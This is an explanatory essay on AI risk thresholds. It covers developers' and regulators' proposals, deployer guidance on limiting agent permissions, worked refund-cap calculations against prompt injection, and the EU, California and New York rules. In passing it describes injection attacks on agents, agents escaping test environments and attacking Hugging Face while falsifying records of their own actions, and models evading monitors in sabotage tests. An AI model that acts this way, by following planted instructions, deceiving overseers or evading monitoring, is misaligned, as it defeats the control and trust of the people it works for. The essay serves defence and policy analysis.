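Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for damage caused by carelessness even if they follow the rules. He had been moving towards binding rules for some months. In June he proposed mandatory testing and argued that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

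The two November proposals agree that developers should have to show better safety before they cross a threshold, but they differ on who decides.

| Question | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Developers, through shared standards | A qualified agency, under the law |
| What does it measure? | Perplexity and other evaluations | Capability, at levels still to be chosen |
| Who checks? | Not specified | Official or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
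| What if a developer fails? | Not specified | The authorities can block training or deployment |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common metric. The proposals could be combined, with embedded evaluators checking the scores and a law setting the consequences.

In September, Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

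Parts of Amodei's plan would be hard to verify. He has not proposed values for the capability thresholds. The waiting period depends on deciding which models are "much more capable" and which research counts as safety work, but a better way to find a model's mistakes could also help to train a stronger successor. An embedded evaluator could inspect the records of what the model did but would still have to judge what the work was for. Anthropic is testing a shorter version of the rule, in which it waits 14 days after training before using a new frontier model for research to improve its successors. The trial might show whether staff can separate safety work from that research, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei proposes.

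Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

That concern limits what a national law can achieve. It could stop American developers from using one another's carelessness as an excuse, but they could still point to developers in China. Amodei proposes seeking safety coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. Each government would then need a way to check that the other's developers were respecting the thresholds, and neither is likely to give foreign evaluators the kind of access he wants domestic evaluators to have.

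## Thresholds inside organisations that deploy agents

Most organisations that use AI agents did not build the underlying model. An online shop that lets an agent answer customers and pay refunds can decide which records the agent can open, how much money it can send and which actions need a person's approval, but it can't retrain the model or change the developer's capability thresholds. Thresholds inside these organisations are therefore mostly limits on the agent's permissions and actions.

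Organisations that deploy agents also need thresholds for much smaller losses. A \$50,000 mistake could close a small shop but would be far too small to count as severe harm in a developer's safety framework.

### What the guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* for organisations that deploy agents. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend giving each agent the fewest permissions its task allows (least privilege). They suggest considering alternatives first, since an organisation may be able to drop a repetitive process instead of automating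 it.

For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies recommend that several agents agree before one of them acts. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An organisation can give an agent more autonomy as evaluations go well, and take it back after failures.

Organisations that restrict agents to low-risk tasks still need rules for high-stakes actions, because an agent with a harmless task can do something harmful. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The company therefore needs a threshold for each action as well as for the task.

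Singapore's guidance is more permissive. Under the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), each organisation weighs an agent's risks against its benefits and decides whether the residual risk is tolerable. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. The government launched the framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA later revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies.

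IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and its guidance lets users add their own limits. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which distinguishes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In IMDA's version, a person approves every action, approves only significant steps, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or just audits the agent's work afterwards.

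The University of California, Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (February 2026) recommends several risk tiers below the intolerable level, so that an organisation has time to respond before risk reaches that level, according to Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*. An agent that breaches a threshold should shut down automatically, with manual shutdown as a last resort, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026). PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile also covers the duties of developers, vendors, buyers and users, including disclosure of an agent's level of autonomy.

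The agencies' rule is the safest of the three, but many companies will ignore it because they want agents to pay refunds or handle customers' data. Those companies need a way to decide which permissions are too risky to grant.

### What the thresholds measure

Six variables cover most of what matters. The table applies them to two versions of a refund agent.

| Variable | Lower risk | Higher risk |
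|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads order records | Pays refunds and edits customers' accounts |
| Sensitivity of data | Sees order numbers and prices | Sees home addresses and bank details |
| Reversibility | Drafts a refund that staff can cancel | Sends money to a new bank account |
| Value at stake | Up to \$20 per refund | Up to \$2,000 per refund |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Reads a form with fixed options | Reads emails, attachments and web pages |
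| Time without review | Staff check every hour | Nobody looks until Monday |

IMDA separates factors that make harm worse from factors that make it more likely. Access to outside systems does both, because the agent can leak data to them and attackers can use them to send it instructions. Google and the Singapore government saw both problems when they tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In some runs, a malicious chatbot got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. In another test, the agent often entered personal details that applications for social assistance didn't require, without being attacked.

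Reversibility is easy to misjudge because a task that can be undone can have side effects that cannot. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. Booking a class is a very low-risk task, and the user could presumably have cancelled the booking. But the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not asked for and which it could not undo.

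An organisation shouldn't simply average the six variables. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can only sort them is fairly safe, as is one that pays invoices but reads only internal records. An agent that both reads strangers' emails and pays invoices is much more dangerous than either, because a stranger's email can lead to a payment. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow to see what it could affect. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its internal agents very wide access to information, but its staff vet every outside message before the company's public-facing agent reads it.

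Permissions that were reasonable at first can also become dangerous over time as other systems come to depend on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

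### Matching actions to mitigations

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation to businesses, used such variables to sort internal IT requests into tiers, according to IMDA. It scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier, which the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, such as fixing a failed connection between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

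The scheme is sensible, but its lowest tier repeats the gym problem. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can reverse the reset but not undo what the impostor has already read. A reviewer checks a sample of these actions biweekly, which could be days too late. Dayos would do better to score the worst plausible consequence of an action instead of the action itself.

A shop could set up its refund agent as follows.

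| Action | Mitigation |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or draft a reply | Log the action and check a random sample |
| Pay a refund below a cap | Log it, check a larger sample and limit refunds per customer |
| Pay a refund above the cap | Require a person's approval first |
| Change bank details, delete logs or widen its own permissions | Give the agent no access |
| Any action after a warning sign, such as a burst of similar refunds | Suspend automatic payments until a person has investigated |

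Logs let the shop find out what happened, provided the agent can't edit them. Sampling usually finds common mistakes but often misses rare attacks. If staff check 5% of automatic refunds and five of the month's refunds are fraudulent, they have a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five ($1-0.95^5$). With twenty fraudulent refunds, the chance is 64%.

For moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by other agents. How reliable this is depends on how different those agents are. If an attacker's text fools each of two agents 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time. But two copies of the same model reading the same text tend to make the same mistake, so the figure could be close to 10%. A second agent helps more if it never sees the customer's message and only checks the proposed refund against the order and the shop's rules.

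Where possible, the shop should put these limits in software that the agent cannot override. IMDA prefers blocking a tool to prompting an agent not to use it, because an agent may ignore or misread a prompt. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It is building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

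Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed risk tiers and levels of autonomy are increasingly insufficient on their own, because agents change and blur the categories. They propose tracking an agent along several dimensions and adding controls as its position on them changes. This describes agents better than a tier does, but the organisation still has to measure the dimensions and choose the points at which controls apply. A shop can check a dollar cap much more easily than an autonomy score.

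### A cap for a refund agent

The following example is invented. A shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 50 contain prompt injection, and 10% of the injections succeed, so the agent pays five refunds it shouldn't. The shop has decided to tolerate a loss of \$1,000 a month from such attacks. If each successful attacker takes the largest refund the agent can pay automatically, the highest acceptable cap is

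$$\text{cap} = \frac{\text{tolerated loss}}{\text{injected requests} \times \text{success rate}} = \frac{1000}{50 \times 0.1} = 200$$

The agent can therefore pay refunds of up to \$200, and a person must approve anything larger. The limit comes from the expected-loss formula used for cyber thresholds, rearranged to give the largest loss per success.

Now suppose testing shows that 40% of injections succeed. Twenty attacks a month would then get through, and at \$200 each the expected loss would be \$4,000. To return to \$1,000, the shop has to lower the cap to \$50 or add another mitigation. For example, a filter that removed three quarters of the injected requests before the agent read them would cut successful attacks back to five a month, so the cap could stay at \$200.

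Lowering the cap is quicker, but it gives reviewers more work. Suppose 500 requests a month are for more than \$200 and 3,000 are for more than \$50. If a reviewer spends four minutes on each and costs \$30 an hour, lowering the cap from \$200 to \$50 raises the shop's review costs from \$1,000 to \$6,000 a month. The shop would pay an extra \$5,000 to prevent \$3,000 of fraud, so a filter that cost less than \$5,000 a month would be the better choice.

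The shop might also conclude that its \$1,000 limit was too strict, and it could be right. But a limit that rises whenever a test goes badly doesn't restrict anything, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide whether to raise it and record the reason. The lower cap should apply until then.

IMDA describes a cap on the payroll agent used by Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits. A tight ceiling works well for payroll because the company knows roughly what it will pay. A shop can't predict its refunds as precisely, so a ceiling on total refunds has to be looser, which leaves more room for fraud.

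### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that attackers try only once, but an attacker who finds wording that works will probably use it again. If the five successful attackers each made ten more successful requests the next month, the shop would lose another \$10,000. An attacker could also split a \$1,000 claim into five claims of \$200 to stay under the cap.

A limit per customer helps with both problems, though attackers can open new accounts. A more effective rule lets the agent send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and never for more than the order's price. An attacker would then have to buy something first and could only get that money back. The shop would still lose the goods, but the fraud would be less profitable and harder to repeat.

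The \$1,000 is also an average. With 50 independent attempts and a 10% success rate, more than five attacks would succeed in about 38% of months, putting the shop over its limit. To stay within \$1,000 in at least 95% of months, the shop has to allow for nine successes, which means a cap of about \$110.

Losses can be much larger when nobody is watching. If the agent can pay 20 automatic refunds an hour, each capped at \$200, an attacker with a reliable method could take up to \$48,000 overnight while staff are away for 12 hours. Automatic suspension after a burst of similar refunds limits how many the attacker can collect, which the cap alone does not.

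The agent can also lose money without an attacker. If it overpays 0.5% of the 9,950 honest requests by \$20 each, it loses about \$1,000 a month. Speeki reports that the Berkeley profile warns about small errors adding up like this. The shop should either divide its tolerated loss between fraud and mistakes or set a separate limit for each.

The figure of 50 may also be too low, because it can include only the injections the shop detected, and any it missed are probably the ones most likely to fool the agent. A limit in dollars also doesn't cover an attack that makes the agent reveal another customer's address. The shop has to prevent that by restricting which records the agent can open.

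### Approval by habit

The cap works only if the person who reviews larger refunds checks them carefully. Someone who approves hundreds of similar requests a day may start approving them without checking them. Suppose reviewers let through one in ten of the fraudulent refunds that the agent passes to them. If 20 attackers fool the agent and ask for \$2,000 each, two succeed, and the shop loses \$4,000. The shop would have lost the same amount without lowering the cap, and attackers now gain more by asking for larger refunds.

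IMDA warns of fatigue from too many alerts and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially after it has been reliable for a while. It does not give figures for how often reviewers approve bad actions, so its evidence is mostly indirect. Tencent lets users of its coding agent relax the approval settings for low-risk projects, partly to avoid alert fatigue. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let its developers run agents in sandboxes so that people had fewer commands to approve. These changes suggest that constant approval was a burden, but they do not show how many harmful commands people had approved.

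A reviewer can also pay attention and still make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Response times help identify rushed reviews. A reviewer who gets through 3,000 refunds in 17 hours spends about 20 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to compare a claim with an order. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If 20 of the 3,000 refunds are fraudulent, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.7% of all refunds and a careless one might reject none. In a month with few attacks, their records would look the same.

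A better test would be to plant fake requests. If the shop adds 40 fraudulent claims to the queue without telling the reviewers, and they catch 36, it knows they miss roughly 10%. It can use that figure in its calculation instead of assuming that human approval always works. It can also see whether reviewers do worse late in the day or when the queue is long.

How well review works also depends on what reviewers see. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear instead of showing long logs, and Tencent's agent explains complex commands in plain language. This makes review easier, but if the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who has fooled the agent may also control what the reviewer reads. The reviewer should at least see the order, the amount and where the money is going, taken directly from the shop's records.

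People can avoid some of these problems by reviewing actions afterwards, when they are under less pressure. But Stanford Law School objects that the Berkeley profile's checkpoints review what an agent has already done. Later review is usually fine for a draft reply or a change to an order note, but it can be too late for a payment. The shop can therefore require advance approval only for actions it can't undo, which also gives reviewers fewer requests and more time for each.

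The objection is right that human approval is a weak safeguard when there is too much to approve. That isn't a reason for the shop to remove it, since reviewers who miss one fraudulent refund in ten still stop the other nine. But the shop shouldn't grant the agent a permission that would be tolerable only if reviewers never made mistakes. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not make the payment, as IMDA recommends.

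### When to review a threshold

A cap is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are true, so the shop needs to decide in advance which events will make it recheck them.

| Trigger | What may have changed | Response for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The routes by which attackers can reach the agent | If it can now open attachments, test injections hidden in them |
| A wider permission | The loss from a single mistake | If it can now pay into any bank account, require approval for those payments |
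| A model update | The share of injections that succeed | Repeat the injection tests, with a \$50 cap until the results are in |
| An incident | Any assumption, including ones nobody wrote down | Suspend automatic refunds, find the cause and recalculate the cap |
| New intelligence | The number of attackers or their methods | If another shop reports wording that works, test it at once |

IMDA suggests matching the depth of the review to the change. A small edit to the agent's instructions may need only a light check, while a new model may need a full review. This saves effort, but small edits can have large effects. If a shop tells its agent to be more generous with unhappy customers, it may also make the agent easier to fool. Running a standard set of injection tests after every change would catch many of these problems with little effort.

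In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) argue that threat models for agents go out of date because developers keep adding tools, plugins and memory. They recommend automatically checking every code change and blocking those that introduce a critical threat. When they scanned a typical agent with five tools, they found that a user's message could lead to commands running on the company's server with no check in between. They report that the vast majority of the agents they scanned had effectively no validation between a user's text and the agent's tools.

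Leath and Huang built the scanner that produced these findings, so they have an interest in the result, but the method is sound for changes an organisation makes itself. It would not catch a change made by someone else. If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the success rate of injections could rise from 10% to 40% without any change to the shop's code.

### What deployers need from developers

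The shop therefore needs notice before a model changes, and preferably the option to keep the old one until it has finished testing the new one. It also needs to know how often the model follows planted instructions. It can't infer this from a developer's cyber rating, because a model can be very good at hacking and still resist injection well, or be poor at both.

The shop could measure the rate itself, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 test injections succeed, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The resulting cap could be anywhere from \$60 to \$1,600. A developer can run thousands of tests and get a far more precise figure, but it wouldn't quite match the shop's rate, because the developer doesn't know the shop's instructions, tools and customers. The shop could use the developer's figure as a starting point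 and run its own tests to check whether its agent does much worse.

Deployers can test for some risks that model developers cannot. City Developments, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal information to employees who weren't allowed to see it. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel logged in with seven user accounts, each with different access rights, and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden topics. The model's developer could not have run this test, because it depended on the company's rules about which employees may see which information.

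IMDA advises organisations to ask vendors what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to look for features such as separate credentials for each agent and logs of every tool it uses. Contracts can set out who is responsible for security and performance. MSD is more cautious about agents that come with other companies' software, and by default keeps them inside that software and away from the rest of MSD's systems.

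*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility for managing agents. A small shop has little power to make a large developer disclose anything. If a vendor can't provide the controls an organisation needs, IMDA suggests choosing another product or giving the agent less to do. The shop could also set its cap per request as though every injection succeeded. With 50 injected requests and a tolerated total loss of \$1,000, the cap would be \$20.

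## Laws that require developers to publish thresholds

Governments can make large AI developers disclose their thresholds, which a small customer can't do. The European Union and California already require the biggest developers to explain how they set thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. In the EU and California, the developer still decides first how much risk is acceptable. The two systems differ mainly in how much a regulator can see and what it can do if it disagrees.

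### The EU's code of practice, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, but gives few details. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts, including Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, led the drafting. Ziosi and Anderljung have also written on how developers should manage risk and set thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the relevant part.

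A developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model. Every signatory has to cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, using a list of possible sources of risk. The list, published a year before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, includes access to tools, weak human oversight and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

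The developer then writes scenarios for each risk and models how the harm could come about, which the code calls "risk modelling". Next, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can express these as ranges, in percentages and euros, or with a word such as "moderate", so a signatory doesn't need simulations like SaferAI's.

The estimate helps determine whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, and can add estimates of risk or the model's tendencies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended a similar approach in 2024, with capabilities as the main test and risk estimates in support. The developer must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define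 a higher one.

The code requires the developer to add an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't give a size or a method of calculating one. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the mitigations may fail.

The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. Finally, it records its reasoning in a Model Report, including the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

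Developers must complete the full process only before releasing a model and when something important changes afterwards, such as the tools the model can use. During development, they can run lighter tests at points they choose. A model that a company never intends to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, might therefore never go through a full assessment.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives much more than the public does.

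| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full report by release, or an interim one with up to 15 business days' grace | A summary of results and mitigations, on the same condition |
| Test records | At least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Nothing required |
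| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing required |

Developers can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the public summaries. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Office can therefore check whether a claim matches the evidence, but outsiders mostly have to trust that it has done so.

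Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce the rules behind the code during the code's first year. In May 2026 it still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement.

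Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market.

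The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, external evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can run its own tests on the model.

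The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

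Reporting deadlines can't do much about that problem, because they don't make a developer notice an incident sooner. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, so the code could have required a report by 25 July.

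Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but the sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. An investigation could show whether the Act covers internal research, the stage at which the harm occurred.

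The Office also needs enough staff to read what developers send. It added 38 people in August 2026. A year earlier, the experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act as a whole.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies much more on publication. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

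The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenues above \$500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether a model has reached them, applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

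The law requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the description doesn't have to be precise. An earlier version of the bill called for a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It also confidentially sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

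California does define the harm it is concerned with. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
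- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a severity but no probability. A one-in-ten chance of such an incident each year is surely "material", but it is unclear whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is. The law also doesn't require developers to keep the risk below any particular level.

The cyber part of the definition is narrower than most developers' own thresholds. It covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it roughly matches the threshold for autonomous attacks but not the one for helping non-experts. The 2025 espionage campaign might have fallen outside the definition even if it had caused \$1 billion in damage, because people chose the targets and approved important steps. The EU code, by contrast, includes lowering the barriers for human attackers.

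Counting each incident separately also excludes losses that build up gradually. If criminals used an agent for thirty separate attacks a year that cost \$50 million each, the total would be \$1.5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit.

Developers can disregard information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is well designed because information available only from a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify, so a developer can't justify a careless release by pointing to an earlier one.

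Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could cover the Hugging Face attack, since some agents falsified records of their own actions. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exemption that covers any structured testing.

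A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to \$1 million per violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* also applies the penalty to a company that fails to follow its own framework, and lets only the state's Attorney General sue. The penalty makes following the framework a legal duty instead of a voluntary promise, though \$1 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

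Enforcement also depends on someone discovering violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an official who has only a redacted summary may not know what information to request.

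### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. A permanent office could develop the expertise to recognise a weak framework, while an Attorney General who takes on only an occasional case might lack it.

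Illinois' SB 315 addresses the objection about enforcement more directly by providing for audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 of whether a developer had substantially followed its own protocol, but legislators removed that requirement.

An auditor with access to internal records can find violations that a reader of public documents can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have looked at OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy. But an auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework still has to interpret any unclear rules in it. In this case, the auditor would have had to decide whether High cyber capability alone required safeguards against misalignment.

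### Loss of control in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it gives the EU's AI Office. Its approach to loss of control is particularly relevant to agents, because the older Preparedness Framework had no threshold for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI defines loss of control by combining the two legal definitions. Loss of control means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades its developer's controls or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of this risk but doesn't publish the estimates in the framework.

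It then places models in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives people in narrow tests that prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection in varied tests, including by chain-of-thought monitors |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

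OpenAI chooses a tier much as it does under the Preparedness Framework, by making an overall judgement from test results and expert evidence. It decides whether to accept the remaining risk after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". The only example it gives of a margin is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. This makes the choice of tier cautious, but it doesn't allow for safeguards that work less well than expected.

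If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further mitigations "sufficiently minimize" it. The mitigations depend on the model and how people will use it, and the framework doesn't list which ones a Tier 2 or Tier 3 model needs.

A reader would struggle to apply this to GPT-6 Astra. Astra sometimes evaded monitors in OpenAI's sabotage tests, but Tier 2 requires a model to do so "reliably". It is also unclear what happens when a model meets the description in one column but not the other. Even if OpenAI announced the tier, a reader couldn't tell from the framework which safeguards were required.

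The EU code requires a signatory's framework to describe in general terms the mitigations for each tier, and to estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. OpenAI's public version includes neither the description nor the estimate. The AI Office may have both in the full text, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily broken the code. But without them, the public version omits the link between thresholds and mitigations, which outsiders most need to check whether the company keeps its commitments.

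Cyber Tier 3 uses the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September. If Astra is therefore in Tier 3, the code requires a higher tier, which the May version does not have.

OpenAI's framework gives more than 50 "fatalities" as an example of severe harm, whereas California counts deaths or serious injuries. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the state's definition but not OpenAI's example. OpenAI says elsewhere in the framework that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the difference is probably loose drafting, but staff who relied on the example could miss an incident they have to report.

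The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal models only "in some cases" where a model might get around oversight. The tiers for autonomy and evasion that OpenAI published two months before the Hugging Face attack may therefore not have applied to the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except those for risks from AI self-improvement.

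Having two frameworks may also weaken accountability. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its official framework, which OpenAI has designated as the new document. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could argue that breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework doesn't violate the requirement to follow the official framework. The state could reply that the two documents refer to each other, or that the promise was a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also prohibits.

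Documents that developers publish to comply with the law can cover risks that their voluntary policies leave out. Jackson and colleagues point out that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The EU code requires signatories to define tiers for cyber offence, so the law probably explains at least part of the difference.

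### Whether the law should set the threshold

Supporters of a legal threshold argue that a company shouldn't decide how much danger to impose on other people, especially when it profits from a lenient threshold. Developers' existing frameworks are good evidence for this argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some of these policies have changed since, but the tiers OpenAI published in 2026 still don't include a numerical limit on risk.

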